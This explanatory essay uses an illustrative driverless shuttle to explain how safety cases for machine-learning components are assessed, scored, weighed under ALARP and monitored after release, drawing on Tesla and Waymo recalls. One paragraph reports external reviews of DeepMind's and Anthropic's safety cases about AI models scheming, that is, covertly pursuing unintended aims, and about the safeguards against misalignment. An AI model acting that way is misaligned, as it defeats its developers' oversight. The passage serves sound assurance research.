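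Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, describe three ways to calculate a score:

- In a Bayesian network, the user gives each item of evidence a probability and sets how strongly each claim depends on those below it.
- In a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability, the user rates how acceptable each item is and, separately, how sure they are of that rating.
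- In Certus, which Diemert and Weber developed, the user chooses from nine levels of belief, from "reject" to "certain", and writes rules for combining them.

There is a reasonable case for scores. Diemert and Weber counted the elements in six published arguments and found an average of 370, too many for anyone to weigh in their head. To score an argument, the author has to state how much each step can be trusted, which helps locate the weakest one. Without a common scale, it is also hard to tell whether a revision has made an argument stronger. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) calls measuring confidence an important and open issue.

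The work may also take a manageable amount of time. Diemert and Weber estimate that scoring an argument with about 350 elements would take 13 hours with Certus, 14 with the Bayesian network and 26 with the Dempster–Shafer method. They calculated these times from a model rather than by timing assessors. They allowed five minutes for each judgement about evidence, which accounts for 11 of the 13 hours with Certus. An assessor who had to check whether a monitor's test images resembled real traffic would need far longer than five minutes.

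The main objection is that nobody has shown that the scores are right. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) reports that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), they concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone recommends them for decisions about critical systems. To validate a score of 95%, researchers would need to check whether about 95% of the top claims were true across many safety cases with that score.

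A score can also depend on how the author draws the diagram. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the six claims about the radar check and multiplies the figures as if the claims were independent, the result is 74%. If the author had written one broad claim instead, the assessor might have given it 95%. The less detailed argument would then score higher, although the shuttle is the same.

Supporters can reply that a good method allows for what the author has overlooked. In the Bayesian network, the author can set a probability that a claim is false even if everything below it is true. This would prevent the false 100%, but the author has to guess that probability, and one who had not thought about label quality would have little reason to set it high.

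Scores therefore seem useful for finding weak steps and deciding where to collect more evidence, but they are a poor basis for approving the shuttle. The assessor should also not confuse them with the statistical confidence of a test, which does not account for doubts such as whether provoked misses resemble real ones.

### Looking for weak points

Assessors can also examine an argument's weak points without quantifying them. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, look for doubt in the context, the evidence and the inference from evidence to claim. They apply this to a pedestrian detector with a monitor that raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data.

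| Where the doubt lies | Problem with the monitor | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Nobody can define precisely which inputs count as unfamiliar, partly because nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like | Detect all obstacles, human or not, or restrict where the vehicle may drive |
| Evidence | Unfamiliar inputs are rare, so it is hard to test whether the monitor detects them | Dedicated tests, including artificial or altered images |
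| Inference | Unfamiliar inputs may cause only a small share of the detector's failures | Experiments on how often such inputs occur and how often they lead to errors |

Developers often neglect the inference from a measure's performance to its effect on safety, for example when they treat a monitor's success at detecting unfamiliar images as proof that it makes the vehicle safer. Burton and Herd want researchers who propose a new method to show that it works and that it is relevant to the safety requirement. For measures around the model, they ask for evidence of the types and proportion of remaining errors that the measure deals with.

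Burton and Herd also think that developers may be able to make a convincing argument for a model that nobody can interpret, if the surroundings and the task are well understood. If the surroundings, the task and the model are all highly uncertain, they think no convincing argument is conceivable with current methods. The shuttle's fixed route is therefore an advantage, because its maker can study every crossing on it, which the maker of a vehicle that may drive anywhere cannot do.

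### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason why the argument could be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a trial in which the radar check failed to stop the shuttle for a child. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, engineers may have made the detector miss people by blurring images of them standing in the open, where radar works best.

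The author adds each defeater to the diagram next to the claim it threatens. The developers can answer it with new evidence, change the system or narrow the claim. If they can do none of these, they have to record it as a residual doubt. The usual gaps in the table of six claims make a good starting list, but large arguments need many more. The published arguments that Diemert and Weber counted contain, on average, 99 defeaters and about 20 residual doubts.

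Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, a full argument that the claim is false. Writing one can help people see faults in a design they have spent months defending. Formal proof revealed the missing claim about labels without anyone having to suspect the labels, but it works only where engineers can state every claim precisely. Defeaters can cover vaguer doubts, such as whether the labellers were careless, but only if somebody thinks of them.

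The shuttle maker's 100 real misses are too few to resolve the defeater about blurred images. Even if the mitigations would have prevented an injury in all 100, up to 3% of real misses could still get past them, causing up to 30 injuries per million encounters, three times the limit. The maker has to collect more real misses or show that the simulation closes the gap. Until then, the safety case should state the figure of 30 so that the assessor can see how large the doubt is.

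In 2026 outside reviewers also assessed safety arguments for the most capable AI models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself and still expected its argument to hold in the near future. The reviewers found that DeepMind had neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued both that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would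 probably prevent catastrophic harm from most kinds of misalignment, meaning unintended aims or behaviour. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though METR states that it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check. The two claims in Anthropic's report need separate evidence. Limited capability could keep the risk low even if the safeguards worked badly, so Anthropic would need good evidence for the safeguards before it could rely on them for a more capable model.

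## Deciding whether the remaining risk can be accepted

Once the safety case is complete, the maker has to decide whether to release the shuttle, and the assessor has to decide whether to approve it. Both should first compare the shuttle's risk with the fixed limit. If the risk exceeds the limit, the maker can add a safety measure, narrow the ODD or abandon the release. If the risk is within the limit, they still have to ask whether the maker must reduce it further, because British safety law can require a company to reduce a risk that is already below a limit. The shuttle figures are again illustrative.

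### Comparing the risk with the limit

The assessor should compare the upper confidence bound on the injury rate with the limit. If the assessor used the best estimate instead, a shuttle whose true injury rate is slightly over the limit would pass almost half the time.

Suppose the maker has not managed to improve the radar check, so the shuttle still causes 45 injuries per million encounters, 40 from missed pedestrians and 5 from false stops, and the limit is 10. If the maker counted those 45 injuries in one million simulated encounters, even the lower confidence bound is about 35, so more testing would not help.

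Narrowing the ODD may not be enough either. If 25 of the 40 missed pedestrians were injured in fog, excluding fog would still leave the shuttle at about twice its limit. The maker therefore lowers the shuttle's maximum speed. At lower speeds, the shuttle misses fewer pedestrians, collisions are less severe, and fewer passengers lose their balance when it stops. If this prevents 80% of both kinds of injury, 8 pedestrian injuries and 1 passenger injury per million remain, for a total of 9 per million.

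The estimate of 9 injuries per million encounters is just below the limit of 10. If the maker counted 9 injuries in one million simulated encounters, the true rate could be as high as 16 per million at 95% confidence. At the same injury rate, the maker would need to simulate about 28 million encounters to bring the upper bound below 10, four times as many as for the earlier estimate of 8.

More testing reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. The shuttle passes only if the cap avoids at least 78% of injuries, and at 75% about 11 would remain. The maker has also not measured the harm from the monitor's needless slowdowns. If these slowdowns injured 10 people per million encounters at the old speed, and the cap avoided 80% of those injuries, the remaining 2 would bring the total to 11. A margin of one injury is too small when the maker knows of a harm it has not measured.

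### The duty to go further

ALARP comes from British workplace safety law, and its main legal authority is a 1949 judgment about a coal mine. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the judgment, an owner who broke this duty could escape civil liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable.

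The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) bases its guidance on two passages from that judgment. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it, and is excused only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

The starting assumption is therefore that the company will adopt the measure. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure has to be worth more than it costs. Under ALARP, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, the company must adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

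The legal basis is weaker than this wording suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* objects that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim rather than a criminal case, and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. In a later case under that Act, *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), Lord Jauncey confirmed that a court must weigh the likelihood of a risk against the cost of eliminating it. HSE acknowledges that the courts make the final decision but have given little guidance on what counts as gross disproportion.

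ALARP applies mainly to a middle range of risk. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes an unacceptable region at the top, a broadly acceptable region at the bottom, and a region between them where a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests an upper boundary of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public, and a lower boundary of 1 in a million. HSE first set out this approach for nuclear power and does not apply the same limits to every industry. It is reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but still relies on the framework and has not changed its principles.

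With the speed cap, the shuttle's average risk is near the lower boundary. A fleet that covers a million kilometres a year has about 30,000 encounters and so injures about 0.27 people a year. If one injury in 40 is fatal, as in the earlier comparison with human drivers, and 5,000 people use the route, their average risk of death is about 1 in 740,000 per year. But HSE assesses risk for a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed. Someone who crosses the route ten times as often as average would face a risk of about 1 in 74,000 per year, well inside the middle region.

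### Weighing the cost of another measure

HSE settles most ALARP questions by checking whether a company follows recognised good practice, rather than by calculation. It does not assume that a practice is good because everyone in an industry follows it. New technology may have no recognised good practice, and then the company has to compare the cost of each further measure with its benefit. Makers of machine-learning components will often have to make this comparison.

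HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* puts the test as a ratio. A company may leave out a measure only if:

cost of the measure ÷ value of the harm it prevents > disproportion factor

One of HSE's examples is a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Over the plant's 25-year life, the expected harm is valued at about £9,300 at 2003 values. The company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk, because HSE considers it unlikely that the required spending would exceed 10 times the value of the harm prevented.

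For the shuttle, the maker considers a thermal camera, which detects people by their body heat. Over 10 million encounters, the shuttle with the speed cap would injure 90 people. The camera would cost £3 million and prevent 30 of those injuries, or £100,000 per injury avoided. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices*, which actually uses 2023 prices, puts the average cost of a road casualty in Great Britain at £99,048. The ratio of cost to benefit is therefore 1.01. Updating the road value for inflation would bring the ratio below 1, so the camera would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit test.

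#### Pricing injuries

Many people dislike putting a price on an injury, but a maker that rejected the camera without any calculation would still be deciding that preventing an injury is not worth £100,000. The British government's appraisal guidance, *Managing risks to the public*, recommends standard values because they make decisions more consistent, leading to more spending on safety in some areas and less where the benefits do not justify it. Besides lost earnings and hospital bills, the values cover pain, grief and suffering, which make up about two thirds of the casualty costs of a fatal collision in Transport Scotland's figures.

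Choosing the right value is harder. For workplace injuries, HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives an average of only £10,000 for a non-fatal case in 2025 prices, because most of these injuries keep people off work for less than a week. The table shows how much the camera's ratio depends on the value chosen and on how well the camera works.

| Assumption | Cost per injury prevented | Value of one injury | Ratio |
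|---|---|---|---|
| Average road casualty | £100,000 | £99,048 | 1.0 |
| All injuries serious | £100,000 | £271,003 | 0.4 |
| All injuries slight | £100,000 | £20,892 | 4.8 |
| Average non-fatal workplace injury | £100,000 | £10,000 | 10.0 |
| Average road casualty, but the camera prevents only 10 injuries | £300,000 | £99,048 | 3.0 |

The road average suits the shuttle best because it covers traffic injuries and deaths. If the maker knows the likely mix of injury severities for the shuttle itself, it should use that instead.

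#### Choosing the disproportion factor

HSE has no formula for the factor. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. These are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The two public figures differ fivefold and people can dispute which applies, so a company that wants to avoid a measure has a reason to call its risk low.

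The choice of factor matters little for the camera, because at the road average the ratio is below even the lowest of these factors. The maker would have to install the camera at any price up to about £5.9 million with a factor of 2, or about £30 million with a factor of 10.

#### Uncertain benefits

The figure of 30 injuries prevented is an estimate that would come from the same kind of simulation as the rest of the shuttle's evidence. HSE warns that the inputs to such calculations can be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the company has already used the extreme value, a ratio less than about 3 times the disproportion factor is not a convincing reason to leave a measure out. With a disproportion factor of 2, the camera's ratio would therefore have to exceed about 6. Only the workplace value gives a ratio that high, and that value is for the wrong kind of injury.

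The 30 must also allow for harm that the camera causes. If the camera made the shuttle stop needlessly and passengers fell and were hurt, HSE would treat the falls as a separate hazard, and the maker must also reduce that risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If the new risk remained greater than the one the camera removes, the maker should not install the camera.

The number of shuttles matters more than any of these. Ten million encounters take about 330 million kilometres of driving, which 33 fleets of the size assumed here would cover in ten years. If the maker supplies only one town, the camera would prevent about one injury in that time. If most of the £3 million is development cost, the cost per injury would then be over £3 million, about 34 times the road value, and the maker could reasonably leave the camera out. A maker that supplies 33 towns must not justify leaving it out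 by doing the calculation separately for each town, because HSE expects companies to assess risk across the whole system.

#### What counts as a cost

HSE does not consider whether a particular company can afford a measure, so a start-up is held to the same standard as a richer company. It counts only costs that fall on the company. For the speed cap, the maker could count lost fares but not passengers' extra travel time. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for major industrial hazards, also requires the company to subtract any savings, such as lower repair bills, from its costs.

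HSE compares each option with the present situation and expects a company to adopt the one that leaves the least risk, provided its cost is not grossly disproportionate, even if another option offers better value for money. Suppose a cheaper camera costs £1 million and prevents 20 injuries, or £50,000 per injury prevented. The maker would still have to buy the £3 million camera.

Cost cannot justify a risk in the unacceptable region either. If every measure that could bring the shuttle's risk below the limit were too expensive, the maker would have to abandon the release.

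### Arguing the limit and ALARP separately

In 2021, a group of safety engineers proposed that the safety case for an AI component should make two separate claims. The first is that the component meets a numerical safety target with a stated level of confidence. The second is that measures taken throughout the component's life have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

The engineers give the example of a traffic-sign recogniser that gets one stop sign in 200 wrong. It might be as good as anyone could reasonably make it, and so satisfy ALARP, but a car that relied on it would regularly ignore other drivers' right of way. A numerical target prevents this. However, AI methods improve quickly, and a maker that has met its target has no reason to adopt better ones unless ALARP also applies.

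The engineers divide the component's life into five phases and set out which claim each phase supports.

| Phase | Supports the numerical target | Supports ALARP |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: defining the task, the conditions of use and the target | Yes | Yes |
| Construction: choosing and training the model | No | Yes |
| Analysis: looking for weaknesses and ways to improve the model | No | Yes |
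| Testing: measuring the finished model on data nobody has used before | Yes | No |
| Operation: using, monitoring and maintaining it | Yes | Yes |

Construction and analysis cannot support the target, because developers keep adjusting the model to the data they use in those phases. Testing cannot support ALARP, because it is meant to measure the model, not improve it. Operation supports both, because developers can use data from the road to improve the model and have to check that conditions still match those in the test. If conditions no longer match, the test result no longer applies.

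The engineers suggest that the chance of wrongly concluding that the shuttle meets the target might have to be below 1 in 10,000. Testing to that level would take about 921,000 encounters without an injury, three times as many as at 95% confidence.

One proposal for ALARP is a stopping rule. Nobody knows what result most development measures should reach, such as what share of a network's neurons a set of tests should activate. Developers would therefore track how much improvement each measure brings for its cost and stop when further effort achieves little. For example, they would keep trying random training settings for as long as the model keeps getting reasonably better.

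This rule is practical but looser than the legal test. Suppose another round of training costs £20,000 and prevents one injury in 10 million encounters. The injury rate falls by only 0.1 per million, which could easily look like a plateau, but the cost is a fifth of the road value, so the legal test would require the maker to go ahead. Other measures may also still help after one has reached a plateau. For example, more images of fog may reduce injuries after new training settings have stopped doing so.

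The engineers expect critics to argue that too little is known about which measures work, and in which combinations, to support the ALARP claim. They concede that practical experience with numerical targets is also limited, and they hope operational data will fill both gaps. Until then, no maker can be sure that it has found every worthwhile measure, but an assessor can still ask which measures the maker considered and what evidence it had for rejecting any it didn't use.

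### The verdict on the shuttle

With both the speed cap and the thermal camera, the shuttle would injure 6 people per million encounters. At that rate, the upper confidence bound would fall below 10 per million after about 2 million simulated encounters, instead of 28 million with the cap alone. If the monitor's slowdowns caused 2 more injuries per million encounters, the estimate would rise to 8 per million, which is still below 10.

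The assessor should therefore refuse the original shuttle, because its 45 injuries per million are far above the limit. The assessor should also refuse the version with only the speed cap, because its margin is too small and adding the camera is reasonably practicable. The version with both measures could be acceptable, but the maker first has to test the complete system, measure the harm from slowdowns and show that simulated misses resemble real ones. The 100 real misses are too few to show this resemblance, so the assessor should not yet approve this version for full release.

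### Who accepts the risk and what they record

An assessor's approval doesn't transfer responsibility for the risk. Under British health and safety law, the person or organisation that creates a risk is responsible for controlling it. Some high-risk activities need consent from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) before they begin, but even a company that has satisfied an inspector may later have to defend its decision in court.

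The person in the company who accepts the risk needs the authority to pay for another measure or stop the release. An engineer who concludes that a camera is too expensive has not accepted the risk of the injuries it would have prevented. The Ministry of Defence (2019) has separate procedures for estimating a risk, judging whether it is ALARP, reducing it, accepting it, and managing the hazard log.

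The record should contain enough for someone who was not involved to check the decision. For the shuttle, that means at least:

- the limit of 10, how the maker derived it and when
- the version of each component tested, and the ODD and speed cap on which the result depends
- the estimated injury rate and its upper confidence bound, including the failed result of 45
- every further measure considered, with its cost, its expected benefit, the disproportion factor used and the reason for any rejection
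- the doubts that remain, and the name of the person who accepted the risk

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* uses the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. Including failed results and rejected measures makes this harder to hide, because a reader can see whether the evidence changed the design. The maker will also need the recorded costs later, because HSE expects companies to review from time to time what new controls are available, and a measure that is too expensive today may become reasonably practicable when its price falls or the fleet grows.

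## Checking after release that the mitigation works

Suppose the assessor lets the shuttle carry passengers in a limited trial, with its speed capped and the thermal camera fitted. Every journey then tests the safety case, provided the maker wrote down its predictions beforehand. The shuttle figures are still illustrative.

Injuries are too rare to show whether the mitigation works. One fleet has about 30,000 encounters with pedestrians a year, so at the estimated 8 injuries per million encounters it would injure someone about once in four years. Even the original shuttle, at 45 per million, would have had a one in four chance of injuring no one in its first year. The maker needs to count something that happens more often.

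### Turning a claim into a prediction

A safety performance indicator links a measurement taken in service to one claim in the safety case and sets a threshold for that measurement. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is probably wrong, even if nobody has been harmed. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses these indicators. Operators collect many other figures, such as alarms per day, but these cannot show that the safety case is wrong unless somebody has decided in advance which values would.

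The table gives two indicators for one fleet. It holds the detector's miss rate at 1,000 per million encounters, although the speed cap should lower that rate.

| | Monitor catches | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The monitor catches 90% of the detector's misses | The radar check makes at most 5,000 false stops per million encounters |
| Prediction | About 27 of 30 misses caught in a year | About 150 a year, or 12 to 13 a month |
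| Threshold | 7 or more of the 30 misses not caught | 25 or more in a month |
| Chance of crossing it if the claim is true | About 3% | About 0.1% in any month |

The first indicator is slow to reveal a problem. If the monitor caught only 80% of misses, a year's data from one fleet would cross the threshold only 39% of the time. Ten fleets would supply about 300 misses a year, enough to reveal a fall to 80% almost every time. Makers therefore have a good reason to pool data from different towns.

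The second works faster because false stops are common. Doubling them would add about one injury per million encounters and bring the total to 9, so the threshold gives a warning before the shuttle reaches its limit of 10. A threshold of 20 a month would be more sensitive, but false stops would cross it by chance in nearly one year in three, and staff might learn to ignore the warnings. The maker should also decide beforehand how to respond when the threshold is crossed, for example by keeping the shuttles out of fog until engineers find the cause.

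### Why missed errors are hard to count

A reviewer can identify false stops by checking the video each time the shuttle brakes. But if the detector misses someone and the monitor doesn't flag it, the log looks the same as it would for an empty road, so the maker can count the monitor's 27 catches but not its 30 misses. If catches fall to 20 the next year, the maker can't tell from the log whether the detector has improved or the monitor has got worse.

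To find the missing cases, the maker needs a separate record of who was there. The maker could put cameras at crossings, or record lidar data and analyse it afterwards. People could also review a random sample of video, but a sample of 3,000 encounters would contain only about three misses. The separate record must not share the shuttle's weaknesses. If a roadside camera recorded 26 of the 27 people the monitor caught but only 2 of the 3 it missed, the maker would calculate a catch rate of 93% instead of the true 90%.

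Sometimes the second source of data is outside the company. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses recorded driverless Waymo taxis illegally passing the buses 23 times (Education Week, 2026). After a fatal crash in New Jersey in August 2026, by contrast, the manufacturer had the information that outsiders lacked. Police described a driver who had lost control, but Tesla's report to the US regulator, NHTSA, listed the car's driver assistance as engaged, according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged'* (Lambert, 2026). This does not show that the system caused the crash, but the police account alone gave no reason to check whether it had.

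### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot steers a Tesla within its lane and controls its speed, while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. The hazard was that drivers stopped watching, or used Autopilot where it was not designed to work. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars for a software update. Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings.

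The fix had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

- an optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the lever and switches off both steering and speed control if the driver accidentally overrides the steering
- stricter attention checks near traffic controls off the highway
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail the attention checks
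- larger and higher warnings on the screen of two models

Neither NHTSA document gives a figure from Tesla for how many crashes these changes would prevent.

By late April 2024 NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In 9 of them the car hit something in its path, in 6 it lost grip, and in 5 the driver had accidentally cancelled the steering while the speed control stayed on. The optional setting targets that last kind of crash, but it was off by default, and drivers could change it while driving. NHTSA did not say how many of those five drivers had turned it on. Its laboratory also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found that the update had not changed when the warnings began.

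The 20 crashes alone cannot show that the fix failed, because without mileage figures the crash rate is unknown and might have fallen. The laboratory result and the optional setting are stronger evidence against the fix, since neither depends on how far people drove.

NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy is adequate, and asked Tesla for the data needed to test the remedy properly. This included weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, separately for cars with and without the update, and the software version running in each crash. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had calculated how effective each part of the remedy would be. Finally, it asked how Tesla learns of crashes and whether its search methods had changed, because a more thorough search would find more crashes.

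Tesla had meanwhile released other updates, including one to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning. NHTSA asked how much Tesla expected each update to reduce crashes, how much each actually had, and why Tesla had left them out of the recall. These updates also make the recall harder to evaluate, because a fall in crashes on wet roads might come from the hydroplaning update instead.

NHTSA extended the deadline for part of Tesla's answers to September 2024 and does not appear to have published a conclusion by late 2026. Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The software therefore reached nearly all the cars, but an installed update can still have no effect.

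A newer investigation concerns a function more like the shuttle's monitor, the part of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) that should detect poor visibility and alert the driver in time. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of 3.2 million vehicles, and Teslarati reported that the agency would also evaluate Tesla's updates to this function.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped and then drove on. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after video from Atlanta showed one doing this. Waymo had updated the software in all affected cars by 17 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, and filed a formal recall in December.

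Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Yet Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils travelled to and from school. Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and refused, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Two further incidents followed on 12 and 14 January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes of accidents, took up the case.

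On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said its software fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has reached no finding, and the total number of incidents is not public. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

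The incidents after November 2025 are strong evidence that the update did not eliminate the behaviour, but they don't show whether it helped. If a fleet illegally passed 10 buses in the three months before a fix and 15 in the nine school months after it, most of the incidents would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had halved. Waymo's figure is also hard to interpret because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it, and because schools close for the summer.

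Waymo's claim about human drivers could have been the basis for a good safety performance indicator. The indicator would be the number of illegal passes per thousand encounters with stopped school buses, with a threshold based on the rate for human drivers on the same streets. The public reports give neither rate, so nobody outside the company can check the claim.

### Separating the fix from everything else that changed

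Suppose the shuttle's maker updates the radar software to reduce false stops. It compares 400,000 kilometres before the update with 600,000 after it.

| Area | Distance before (km) | False stops before | Rate before (per million km) | Distance after (km) | False stops after | Rate after (per million km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town centre | 300,000 | 57 | 190 | 200,000 | 33 | 165 |
| Outskirts | 100,000 | 3 | 30 | 400,000 | 12 | 30 |
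| All | 400,000 | 60 | 150 | 600,000 | 45 | 75 |

The number of false stops fell by a quarter, and the rate per unit of distance, which corrects for exposure, fell by half. The 95% confidence interval for the new rate runs from 34% to 74% of the old one, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

But the shuttles had also moved to quieter streets. In the outskirts the rate did not change, and in the town centre it fell by only 13%. With the old mix of streets, the new software would have made about 131 false stops per million kilometres:

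(0.75 × 165) + (0.25 × 30) ≈ 131

The improvement is about 12%, not 50%. The confidence interval for the town centre runs from a 43% fall to a 33% rise, so the update may have had no effect.

Splitting the data by area cannot remove the effect of other software changes. If the same update included a retrained detector, the maker could not tell which change had reduced the stops. Makers also tend to release a fix after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better even without the fix.

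A staggered release deals with most of these problems. The maker picks half the shuttles at random, updates only those, and runs both halves on the same routes in the same weeks. It should change nothing else until the comparison ends. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which allows a similar but weaker comparison, because owners who install an update early may drive differently from those who delay. If the fix addresses a serious danger, the maker may not be able to justify withholding it from half the fleet. It can instead run the old software in the background on recorded data and count how often that software would have braked.

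Regulators often have to decide on limited evidence. In July 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had released an update in early 2022. Reports fell from 300 when the investigation opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查*.

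These are counts of reports, not rates, so less driving could have lowered them, though it is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Drivers may also have stopped complaining once the problem was familiar. NHTSA had another reason that did not depend on the counts, which was that in the reported events the cars kept their position in their lanes and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision.

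### Which changes reopen the argument

An indicator crossing its threshold is one reason to reopen the safety case. Another is a change to the shuttle or its route, which the maker should act on without waiting for an indicator to change.

| Change | What loses its support | What the maker has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the detector | The monitor's catch rate, since a better detector can make its monitor less effective | The runs with and without each mitigation, and the count of failure-free encounters |
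| A new camera or radar | The claim that the test data match what the shuttle senses | Tests on recordings from the new sensor, including the alarm thresholds |
| A wider ODD, such as night service or a new street | The miss rate and the estimates of how often each condition occurs | Tests in the new conditions, and the required catch rate if pedestrians are more common there |

The maker has to check that a fix removes the old errors and causes no new ones. The safety-case templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include one for changes such as fixes. Its main claims are that the agreed change is adequate, that engineers implement and deploy it correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. The last claim matters for a fleet that updates over the air, because a faulty update can reach every shuttle in one night.

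Some changes happen without any decision by the maker. If the town opens a school beside the route, the shuttle will meet more children than the maker assumed in testing, although its software and ODD are the same. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* treats whether an argument stays valid over time as a separate source of uncertainty, and recommends refining the argument continuously after deployment. For the shuttle, this means comparing the mix of pedestrians, weather and light on the route with the mix in the tests, perhaps every month.

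### What makers have to report

Under a standing NHTSA order from 2021, carmakers must report a fatal crash if driver assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. The order also covers driverless vehicles and some less severe crashes. Some reports arrive late, and NHTSA has investigated Tesla over repeated delays, according to CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla over delayed crash reports tied to driver-assistance systems*. Outsiders see only redacted versions of Tesla's reports.

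Mandatory crash reporting would have revealed little about the school buses. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The evidence came from video and from a school district with its own cameras. The shuttle's two indicators can likewise reveal problems that crash reports would miss, because both count events that usually injure nobody.

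The EU regulation on driverless vehicles requires manufacturers to do more than report crashes. They must monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-critical occurrences to the approval authority. They must also tell the authority about changes that affect the approved vehicle type, and the authority can ask for new tests.

The EU's rules for medical devices come closest to a legal requirement for safety performance indicators. Manufacturers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident and 10 days if a patient has died. They must also report any statistically significant increase in less serious incidents that could change the balance of benefit and risk. They judge the increase against the frequency predicted in the device's technical documentation, so they must make that prediction before the device goes on sale.
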